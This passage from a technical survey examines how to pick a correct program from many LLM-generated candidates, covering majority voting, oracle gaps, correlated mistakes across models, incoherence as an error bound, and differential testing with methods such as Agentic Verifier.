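where a and b are constants fitted to each curve. When both are negative, c climbs towards 1 ever more slowly. More samples do not always help, though. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 samples.

The same pattern appears in newer work on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that increasing the number of samples from 16 to 32 raised a Qwen model's majority-vote accuracy on TriviaQA from 76.8% to 77.1% and its oracle accuracy from 86.0% to 87.9%.

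### Easy problems, hard problems and repeated mistakes

If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, the oracle's success rate with N samples exceeds that of a single sample by 1 − (1 − p)^N − p. This difference is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. It is largest at p = 0.33 with 5 samples and at p = 0.06 with 64. In large pools, most of the oracle's advantage therefore comes from problems that the model rarely solves, where correct programs are least likely to win a vote.

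Easy benchmarks have few such problems. With 50 programs per HumanEval+ problem from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the oracle and the behavioural vote of Jiang and colleagues both scored 98.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the oracle score was the same but the vote scored 96.3%, a difference of four problems. Strong models now solve nearly all of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) reports a larger gap between the first sample and the oracle on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval+. On LiveCodeBench, with five samples per problem from Qwen3.6-35B, the first sample solved 72.3% of the problems and the oracle 84.1%. Hu did not test a behavioural vote there. Choosing with the public tests solved 80.5%, which achieved about 69% of the possible gain, and never replaced a correct first sample with a wrong program. On HumanEval+, the same model's first sample solved 138 or 139 of the 164 problems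 and the oracle solved 142 to 144, so the pool contained a correct program for only 4 to 6 of the 25 or 26 problems that the first sample failed.

*FindStatBench* (2026) tests models on harder code, asking them to write programs for combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On a subset of 497 tasks, one sample from Qwen3-235B solved 37.0% on average. At least one of five samples was correct on 46.9% of the tasks, but a majority were correct on only 37.4%. Voting could score higher than 37.4%, since a plurality is enough to win. Still, nearly all of the oracle's gain came from tasks where correct programs were in the minority.

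The gap can be small even when accuracy is low, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Hu tested Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The first sample was right 47.6% of the time, the majority vote 46.0%, and the oracle only 50.7%. All five answers were identical in 87.5% of the pools. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave identical answers in 94.4% of its pools, and the oracle added less than one point.

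### Twenty-six ways to reprocess a small model's samples

Voting also competes with simpler methods, and a user who has a few public tests would normally run them first. İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, measured how much further processing adds to that step. The study used three open models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, without further training, and drew 8 programs per problem. The baseline returned the first program that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, which served as the public tests. The study then used the extended tests to check whether that program was correct.

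İşcan compared this baseline with 26 procedures that selected, checked, repaired or eliminated programs, or changed the prompt or the sampling budget, with the same total computation. None improved accuracy reliably. The table gives the number of problems solved by the baseline, by a vote among the programs that passed the public tests, and by an oracle choosing from those programs:

| Benchmark and model | Baseline | Vote | Oracle |
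|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164), DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| HumanEval+ (164), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 126 | 127 | 133 |
| HumanEval+ (164), Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 114 | 116 | 120 |
| MBPP+ (370), DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 128 | 129 | 139 |
| MBPP+ (370), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 259 | 260 | 275 |
| MBPP+ (370), Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 199 | 202 | 216 |

Over the six rows, the vote gained 8 of the 57 problems that a perfect choice would have added, or 14%. This share is lower than on LiveCodeBench partly because the public tests removed many of the wrong programs before the vote.

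One reason İşcan gives for the result is that the models often produced no correct program to choose. On 16 of 30 hard tasks, none of the 16 samples was correct. That evidence is modest, because doubling the pool from 8 to 16 added a correct program on 3 of the 19 tasks that lacked one. Another reason is that correct and incorrect programs were hard to tell apart once they had passed the public tests. A classifier trained to find the correct ones among 255 such programs did no better than chance.

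The last reason is that a selector can beat the majority only when the majority is wrong and a correct program is also present. İşcan calls this the consensus trap and never observed it on 26 tasks built to provoke it. It seems less rare than that in the table, where the vote returned a wrong program on 4 to 15 problems in each of the five rows with any room for improvement, even though a correct program had passed the public tests.

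### Errors in the oracle's own score

Weak tests inflate the oracle's score, and the effect grows with the number of samples. If a model never solves a problem but 2% of its programs pass the tests anyway, the oracle counts the problem as solved with probability 18% for 10 samples and 87% for 100. Majority voting will rarely select a behaviour that appears in 2% of the samples, so its score barely changes. The measured gap then includes points that no selector could earn by finding correct programs.

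Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by sampling programs until one passed the original HumanEval tests, then checking that program with the HumanEval+ tests. In one case, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

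The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others. It rose even though attempts are independent, because models solve easy problems within a few attempts, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on the harder problems that remain. Weaker models also had more wrong programs accepted. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the value of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even if sampling was free.

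Newer benchmarks have better tests but still let some wrong programs through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench in a sample of 101 programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) re-examined submissions accepted by AtCoder, one of LiveCodeBench's sources, and found 4,013 that crashed or gave a wrong answer in at least one new round of testing. That count predates certification of the failures. The error rate is probably higher among the rare programs that only an oracle would find in a large pool than in a typical sample.

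Random variation in the tests also raises the oracle's score. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of choosing among 21 models, points out that taking the maximum of several noisy measurements overstates the true best. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results for the same program. Two issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some patches that did not sort them passed only by chance.

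Other faults in the tests make the oracle's score too low. Brown and colleagues examined 122 AlphaCode contest problems that had Python solutions listed as correct, and found that some of those solutions failed the tests on 35 of the problems. Some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others used inputs that the problem statement ruled out.

The software that extracts a program from the model's reply can also lose correct answers. İşcan's only accuracy gain came from fixing this step. The new code found functions surrounded by prose and renamed them to match the public tests, for instance from `Add` to `add`. It raised the number of problems DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved from 29 to 41 on HumanEval+ and from 128 to 161 on MBPP+. Both results are higher than the oracle scores of 29 and 139, because the oracle could choose only from programs that the standard code had extracted.

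## Why the most common answer can be wrong

Suppose that a model's programs for one problem have behaviour b with probability p(b). As the pool grows, the share of programs with each behaviour approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers. The largest cluster is then almost certainly the most probable behaviour, so with enough samples the vote succeeds if

p(correct) > p(b) for every wrong behaviour b

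and fails if even one wrong behaviour is more probable than the correct one. If the correct behaviour and one wrong behaviour tie for first place, the vote is right half the time, as the proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows.

The oracle only needs p(correct) to be above zero. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that more varied samples help an oracle whenever they give the correct answer some chance, but help a vote only if they make the correct answer the single most likely one. Changing the prompt or temperature can therefore raise the oracle's score while lowering the vote's.

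### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a model's programs for a problem are correct, 35% share one mistake, and the other 45% are each wrong in a different way. The table shows how often a vote picks a correct program, with ties broken at random, and how often it would if 35% were correct and 20% shared the mistake.

| Programs in the pool | Vote (correct 20%, shared mistake 35%) | Vote (correct 35%, shared mistake 20%) | Oracle (correct 20%) |
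|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 57% | 67% |
| 10 | 25% | 73% | 89% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 7% | 93% | over 99.99% |

With 50 programs, the oracle fails only if all of them are wrong, which has probability 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. On average, 10 programs are correct and 17.5 share the same mistake. The difference of 7.5 has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so correct programs tie or outnumber those with the mistake in only about 7% of pools. The vote is therefore right less often than a single program chosen at random, which is right 20% of the time.

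In a pool of 5 or 10 programs, voting does slightly better than a random pick because it removes the scattered mistakes, which rarely collect two votes. Beyond about 17 programs, the shared mistake wins so often that voting's accuracy falls below 20%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this decline as extra samples sharpening a confident wrong answer. An experiment with few samples can therefore show a gain from voting on a problem where one with more samples would show a loss.

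How quickly the vote settles depends on the margin γ, the difference in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over N independent samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) · e^(−Nγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers. Because the margin enters as a square, a problem with a margin of 0.05 needs nine times as many samples as one with a margin of 0.15 for the same guarantee. The formula does not depend on whether the most common answer is correct. For the case where a wrong answer is more probable, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the vote is right with probability below e^(−N(√p(wrong) − √p(correct))²). In the example this limit is 35% at 50 samples, well above the true 7%, but by 200 samples it has fallen to 1.5%.

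*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that, for multiple-choice questions, whether voting works on a problem depends on both the model's accuracy and how its errors are spread over the wrong answers.

### Independent samples that make the same mistake

Newer methods share CodeT's assumption that wrong programs differ from one another. *UCoder* (2025), a method for training code models without reference solutions, assumes that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". *CoSPlay* (2026) improves programs and tests together, then chooses the largest cluster for the same reason. The assumption often holds, and the largest group was mostly wrong in only about 4% of the pools that Cho and colleagues examined, although the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval+ was 6.6%.

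Independent programs can agree on a mistake because they all come from the same lopsided distribution, like the one in the example. The most direct measurement of this effect comes from *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used questions with short answers from GPQA-Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and did not test code.

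For runs of 32 or 50 samples in which the vote chose a wrong answer, they measured the share of samples that gave that answer. They then simulated voters that chose independently according to the model's preferences for that question. To avoid circularity, they estimated those preferences from other runs of the same question. If the simulated voters agreed as strongly as the real samples, the model's preference for the wrong answer was enough to explain the consensus.

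For three GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the measured agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five models with downloadable weights, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both. A simpler simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55% for the GPT-4.1 models, so the preference for particular wrong answers matters a lot.

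The difference between the GPT-4.1 models and the others is hard to interpret because the GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people on a graduate course who each wrote their own prompts, while Zhang and colleagues sampled the other models with one fixed prompt. On AIME, a simulation that let preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the remaining agreement, as expected if different prompts led to different favourite answers. The decomposition also does not explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

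A model's preference for a particular wrong answer can be extreme. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, with the answers in random order. On three of them, the model picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, even though it was partly guessing because Bradley had removed the passages that the questions referred to.

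### What makes programs share a mistake

Engineers studied shared mistakes in software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a vote decides among the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers from two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

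Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents running 23 models. The agents wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

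Most of the faults concerned one piece of geometry. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The smallest circle that covers three points is often the circumcircle, which passes through all three, and many agents computed that circle every time. This simplified Python function makes the same mistake:

```python
from math import dist, sqrt

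def smallest_circle_radius(p, q, r):
    a, b, c = dist(q, r), dist(p, r), dist(p, q)
    s = (a + b + c) / 2
    area = sqrt(s * (s - a) * (s - b) * (s - c))
    return a * b * c / (4 * area)
```

The standard formula for the radius of a circle through three points doesn't always give the radius of the smallest circle that covers them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), it correctly returns about 2.17. For (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), it returns 2.5, although a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) covers all three points. When the triangle has an obtuse angle, the correct radius is half the longest side. Because the formula is standard, different models are likely to use it, and their programs then give the same wrong number. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

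Unclear specifications can also lead programs to agree on a wrong answer. In the same experiment, the specification allowed programmers to check an angle either directly or through its complement. The two checks are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the tolerance-based comparison that the specification required, so some programs failed on borderline cases. Everyday wording can have the same effect. If the task is to "remove the duplicates" from [1, 2, 2, 3], most programs will probably return [1, 2, 3]. Someone who wanted only the values that occur once would expect [1, 3], but a vote would reject the few programs that return it. If the same model also writes the tests, they may contain the same misreading.

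Programs also tend to fail together on boundary cases. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs from twelve models on 224 contest problems. They removed every program that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of the pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than independence would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, the average was 71.8%.

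They also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem with a direct formula, 254 programs used a loop that was too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. On another problem, many programs crashed because they put very large arrays in a small area of memory. In both cases, the programs used a familiar method that worked on small inputs but failed on the same large ones.

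Programs with the same flaw can still fail in different ways. On a problem about connected values in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most of them shared one flaw: they looked at totals such as the size of the grid and ignored the layout. Mistakes like these do less harm to a vote because the wrong votes are spread over several answers. Two programs can also fail the same test with different wrong outputs, so the figures from Nogueira and colleagues overstate the number of pairs that would vote for the same answer.

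Weak inputs can also fail to expose a mistake. All 48 programs in the interceptor experiment had passed 200 random tests, but 21 failed at least one of the million tests that followed. A fingerprint built from 200 such inputs would have put nearly all 48 programs in the same cluster.

Several of these shared mistakes probably come from the models' training data. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared correct solutions from 24 models with human solutions to 1,000 contest problems. For each problem, it took two human solutions that used different algorithms and found that models tended to favor the algorithm more popular among people (a correlation of about 0.70). Its diversity score, which estimates the number of distinct algorithms in a set of solutions, was 14.3 for the human solutions and 4.8 for the most varied model. The study measured only correct programs, so it shows that models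 favor the same algorithms, not that they share bugs. But a habit of choosing the popular algorithm would also lead models to choose it where it does not fit.

Causes like these would also explain why Jiang and colleagues saw the same problems defeat their vote under several models and settings.

### The popularity trap

Ensembles, which pool programs from different models, might avoid this problem because a mistake that one model favours may be rare in another. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) tested this in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* with ten open models, two from each of five families. The models fixed bugs in Java programs from the HumanEval-Java and Defects4J benchmarks and wrote Python programs for LiveCodeBench.

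Each model produced ten programs per problem, so the full pool held up to 100. Each selection rule then picked ten programs, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of them passed the tests. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues chose ten because developers rarely look at more than that many suggested fixes. The rules in the table use the CodeBLEU similarity between each program and the rest of the pool:

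| Ten programs chosen | HumanEval-Java (164) | Defects4J (525) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the others | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Least similar to the others | 109 | 129 | 107 |
| Most diverse set | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| One from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Oracle on the whole pool | 141 | 205 | 185 |
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |

On every benchmark, choosing by consensus solved far fewer problems than the best single model. On Defects4J, it found a working fix for only 25 of the 205 bugs that the pool could fix. Choosing by CodeBERTScore, a similarity measure that uses a neural network, fixed 22. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap, in which models often produce similar wrong programs and a rule that favours similarity filters out the correct ones.

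Their alternative, which favors variety, starts with the programs that have the highest and lowest similarity scores, then repeatedly adds the program furthest from those already chosen until it has ten. It did best on the two repair benchmarks. With the five smaller models on HumanEval-Java, it solved 128 of the 132 problems that their pool could solve. On LiveCodeBench, however, taking one program from each model was better for the full ensemble (169 against 160). With only two models, the diverse choice matched or beat taking an equal share from each, except for two pairs across the three benchmarks, where it lost by one problem each time.

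The experiment is weaker evidence about behavioural voting than the name suggests, because it measures consensus by similarity of text and so does not show how often wrong programs produce the same outputs. The models also used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps the most likely partial programs as it writes, so ten outputs from one model are probably close variants. Picking the ten most similar programs can then use all ten attempts on one idea. The remedy, picking a varied set, also depends on having ten attempts. A varied set is a good choice if tests or a developer will go through it afterwards, but it does not determine which single program to return.

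### Ensembles of different models

The benefit of pooling depends on whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

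Agreement among models can also point to an error in the benchmark. Bradley studied 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer, which didn't match the answer key. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was right. However, the key was right on most questions that the models failed.

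Results on programming tasks are more mixed. Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes among three or five programs and compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the expected gain, and five programs from at least two models achieved 44%. Their rule required more than half the programs to pass a test, which is stricter than a vote for the most common output. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. Even the best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, against 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone, so adding a weaker model can cancel the benefit of variety.

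In that study, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. They counted identical wrong choices from a short list of options, whereas that study counted tests that two programs both failed. Its programs had also passed a filter, and strong models may avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share.

The interceptor experiment is more encouraging. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs from their pool of 48. Per million inputs, a single program failed on 387 on average, and a vote of three failed on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. The remaining failures are probably ones that several programs shared, since a vote of three cannot correct a mistake that two of them make. Voting helped here because 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, so the correct behaviour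 was the most common one.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also reports gains from pairing programs, especially when they come from different models or languages. It counts a pair as successful if either program succeeds, so these are the gains available to an oracle. When the two programs disagree, a vote can only pick one at random.

Pooling solutions from different models adds some variety to the algorithms. In the study by Jangra and Muresan, the diversity score rose from 4.8 for the most varied model to 6.7 for all 24 together. Repeatedly asking one model for a solution unlike its earlier ones gave a score of 8.8. This variety helps a selector only if the correct behaviour becomes the most common one or some other method can recognise it.

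### What disagreement reveals

None of this makes agreement worthless. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show that disagreement sets a minimum on a model's error rate. They define two quantities for a task:

- The error E is the probability that a random program from the model gives the wrong output on a random input.
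- The incoherence I is the probability that two random programs from the model give different outputs on a random input.

Measuring E requires the right outputs, but measuring I only requires running the programs. If two programs give different outputs and only one output is right, at least one of the programs is wrong. The probability that they differ is therefore no greater than the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong:

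I ≤ 2E, and so E ≥ I / 2

If two programs sampled from a model for the same task disagree on 30% of inputs on average, the model's programs for that task are wrong on at least 15% of inputs on average. This bound holds even if wrong programs give the same wrong outputs, but it assumes that every input is valid and has exactly one correct output.

Valentin and colleagues tested the idea with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, using ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. The programs showed some disagreement on 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of the HumanEval ones. They never disagreed on a task without errors, as the inequality guarantees when the reference program is right. Ranking the 16 models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often those programs were wrong, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

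Sampling more programs, and more varied ones, exposed more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed errors in 40% of the tasks that had them, ten revealed errors in 72% and fifty in 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%.

When all the programs for a task agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Agreement made correctness more likely, but a substantial share of the unanimous outputs were wrong. Some of these errors may come from unclear task descriptions, where every program follows one reading and the reference solution follows another. A user who intended the same reading as the reference would still receive the wrong program.

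Incoherence measures uncertainty about a whole pool of programs and cannot identify the correct one. In the worked example, two random programs behave differently with probability 1 − 0.20² − 0.35², or about 0.84, if the chance that two scattered mistakes coincide is negligible. By an analogous inequality for whole programs, also from Valentin and colleagues, at least 42% of the programs are then wrong. This bound stays the same if the correct cluster and the shared-mistake cluster swap sizes. The true share of wrong programs is 80% when the correct cluster is the smaller of the two and 65% when it is the larger. No rule that uses only cluster sizes can choose correctly in both cases, because the sizes are the same.

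A system can still use disagreement among candidates to decide when to generate more programs, ask the user a question or decline to answer. Disagreement also reveals inputs on which candidates differ, but the selector needs evidence about which output is right to choose between them.

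## Finding test inputs on which candidates differ

A discriminating input is a valid input on which two candidates give different outputs. A selector can recognise one by running both programs and comparing their outputs, without knowing which is correct. Engineers call this comparison differential testing and use it to find bugs in compilers and databases, where they rarely have a list of correct outputs. Until a selector finds a discriminating input, two programs that behave differently stay in the same behavioural cluster, like the two prime-checking programs that agreed on 7, 10 and 13.

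### Why random inputs miss differences

A number is abundant if its proper divisors (all its divisors except itself) add up to more than the number. This function tests for it:

```python
def is_abundant(n):
    return sum(d for d in range(1, n) if n % d == 0) > n
```

Suppose another candidate has `>=` in place of `>`. The two programs differ only on perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their proper divisors (for example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). If the problem allows n from 1 to 10,000, only four inputs expose the mistake: 6, 28, 496 and 8,128.

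Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, give the general formula. If a random input separates two programs with probability δ, then m random inputs all miss the difference with probability

(1 − δ)^m

Here δ is 4/10,000, so 50 random inputs have only a 2% chance of exposing the difference, and 512 inputs have a 19% chance. If the problem allows n up to a million, the candidates still differ only on the same four numbers, and the chance with 512 inputs falls to 0.2%.

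The value of δ depends on how the generator draws its inputs. Suppose two programs differ only on the empty list. A generator that picks a length uniformly from 0 to 100 has a 39% chance of producing an empty list at least once in 50 draws, and a 99.4% chance in 512 draws. A generator that starts at length 1 never produces one.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe think that a few hundred tests are enough, because most real bugs affect a sizable share of inputs. For example, 100 random inputs have only a 0.6% chance of missing a bug that shows on 5% of inputs. Subtler bugs are harder to find. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 403 wrong programs from Codeforces. For each problem, a model wrote a random input generator without seeing the wrong program, and the team ran the generator for up to a minute. The inputs broke only 58 programs (14%). The team had favoured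 subtle mistakes, including programs that passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, so the rate for ordinary wrong programs is probably higher. But a selector often has to deal with subtle mistakes too, because the examples in the problem statement already remove many of the obvious ones.

A coverage-guided fuzzer runs a program, records which parts of the code each input reaches, and builds new inputs from those that reached new parts. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fuzzes one candidate for a minute, runs all 18 candidates on the resulting inputs, and returns a central program from the larger of two clusters. On LiveCodeBench, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 40.9% to 54.4%, compared with 46.6% for a vote using model-written tests. It beat that vote for six of the seven models used to generate candidates.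 The two methods also group programs differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inputs.

Fuzzing can miss differences too. `is_abundant` runs the same lines on 6 as on 7, so a fuzzer guided by coverage does not favour 6. Testing every small number would quickly find the difference. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that writes tests for contest problems, combines all small inputs with large random ones and inputs built to defeat common mistakes. The category-based inputs that worked best for Jiang and colleagues also direct the search towards corner cases.

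### Keeping the inputs valid

Correct programs can give different outputs on an invalid input, which splits their vote, so a selector needs to filter such inputs out. Contest organisers do this with an input validator, which *CodeContests+* (2025) defines as a program that checks whether input data is correct.

*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) introduces ProbeGen, which shows a model the code of two candidates and the outputs from its earlier attempts, and asks for an input that separates them. All candidates start in one cluster. ProbeGen picks a pair from the largest cluster, searches for an input that separates them, runs every candidate on it and splits any cluster whose members give different outputs. It does this up to ten times. Another model call rejects differences that do not matter, such as those on an invalid input like a negative number of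 students, or those in list order when the task allows any order.

On LBPP, a set of Python problems, 40.6% of the candidates were correct. Programs from the largest cluster were correct 44.6% of the time with ProbeGen's inputs, but only 40.6% of the time with random inputs or when the filter was removed. The random inputs only had to match the declared types, so their result may be due to invalid inputs as much as to missed differences. The filter makes mistakes. Allamanis and Yin checked a sample of the differences it had accepted between the reference solution and programs that passed the benchmark's tests, and judged 77% of them to be real.

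A validator can fail by accepting invalid inputs or by rejecting valid ones. The second error is easy to overlook, and it can remove the edge cases that expose bugs. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model tests its own validator with inputs that break a rule and with unusual but legal ones, such as a list of length 1, and makes repairs whenever the validator gets one wrong. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly where checking the input is itself a hard problem, such as confirming that a graph has a route through every point exactly once.

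### How Agentic Verifier works

Reading a wrong program does not make it easy to break. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the 324 programs that Sinha and colleagues kept after removing the easy ones, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 48% of the problems. Ma and colleagues trained a model specifically to find discriminating inputs, and called it Agentic Verifier. One attempt goes as follows:

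1. The model receives a contest problem and two candidate programs.
2. Over several turns, it writes and runs Python or C++ code. It can run the candidates on inputs of its choice, look at the results and check inputs against the problem's limits.
3. It returns an input generator, a program that prints one test input.
4. The system runs the generator, checks the input with a validator and runs both candidates on it.

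In the reinforcement learning stage, the model receives a reward of −1 if the input is invalid or the generator is empty, 0 if the two outputs are the same, and 1 if they differ. The penalty discourages the model from submitting inputs that are probably invalid. If an input is valid with probability q and would certainly separate the programs when valid, its expected reward is 2q − 1. An input that is certainly valid but separates nothing gets 0, so the riskier input is better only if q is above one half. The reward does not depend on which program is correct, so it does not train the model to identify the correct one.

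The training data came from public datasets and contest sites, with solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Where a problem had no tests, Ma and colleagues had a model write inputs and ran several reference solutions on them. They kept an input only if a large share of the solutions agreed on the output, because disagreement often meant that the problem accepted several answers or that a solution was mislabelled. This produced about 60 tests per problem. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, then wrote new candidates. The team paired candidates that at least one test could separate, so that every training pair had a discriminating input to find.

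A model also wrote a validator for each problem, and the team discarded any validator that conflicted with the tests. If all the test inputs are valid, this catches validators that are too strict but not ones that are too loose.

Ma and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it to imitate the actions in about 60,000 successful attempts at the task by a larger model, Qwen3-235B. They then trained it for 400 steps on 10,000 difficult pairs using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. On 500 held-out pairs, the share of discriminating inputs rose during the second stage and the share of invalid ones fell.

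To select a program, the system draws random pairs from the candidate pool and uses the trained model to generate one input per pair. It then runs every candidate on every input. On each input, each program that gives the most common output gets one vote, and the program with the most votes wins. In the earlier median example, the correct program C would get four votes, D and E three each, and A and B two each. Unlike the soft version of MBR-Exec, this rule gives no partial credit for agreeing with a smaller group.

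### Results on contest problems

Ma and colleagues tested the method on five contest benchmarks, with candidates from Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 candidates and 512 inputs per problem. For the random inputs, a model wrote generators from the problem description alone, and the same voting rule chose the program.

| Benchmark (problems) | 30B, single sample | 30B, random inputs | 30B, Agentic Verifier | 235B, single sample | 235B, random inputs | 235B, Agentic Verifier |
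|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (307) | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (175) | 66.2 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| OJBench (232) | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| ICPC-Eval (118) | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| CodeForces (64) | 33.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 45.4 | 50.9 |

Random inputs miss many differences between candidates, but voting on them still helps. Averaged over the ten comparisons, it gained 5.9 points over a single sample, and voting on the targeted inputs gained another 3.6. Increasing the pool from 8 to 64 candidates raised the score by an average of 0.2 points with random inputs and 1.6 points with Agentic Verifier. Extra candidates seem to help a vote more when the inputs expose differences between them.

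Some of the leads are small, such as the 0.8 points on OJBench with the 30B model, which amount to about two problems. The largest lead, 6.3 points, is on the CodeForces set, which has only 64 problems and whose tests Ma and colleagues built with the procedure they used for the training data. Both methods get the same number of inputs but not the same computation, because Agentic Verifier needs a model session for every input, while a random generator can produce hundreds. Ma and colleagues do not report oracle scores, so the share of the gap to oracle selection that Agentic Verifier closes is unknown.

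They also compared both sources with the benchmarks' own test inputs, using the 30B model's candidates and up to 64 inputs. The official inputs did much better than random ones on USACO, LiveCodeBench and OJBench, and on USACO 16 official inputs beat 64 random ones. Agentic Verifier's inputs did slightly worse than the official ones on LiveCodeBench and OJBench, and better on USACO. The official inputs have an advantage no real selector has, because the benchmark also uses them for grading. Two programs that agree on all of them normally get the same grade, so a cluster based on the full set should not mix passing and failing programs.

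The training mattered more than the size of the model. In a test with 64 inputs per problem and candidates from Qwen3-235B, Ma and colleagues gave the same task to models without the special training:

| Model that finds the inputs | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (single sample) | 74.7 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained for the task | 78.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained for the task | 79.5 | 43.2 |
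| Agentic Verifier (30B) | 82.4 | 47.3 |

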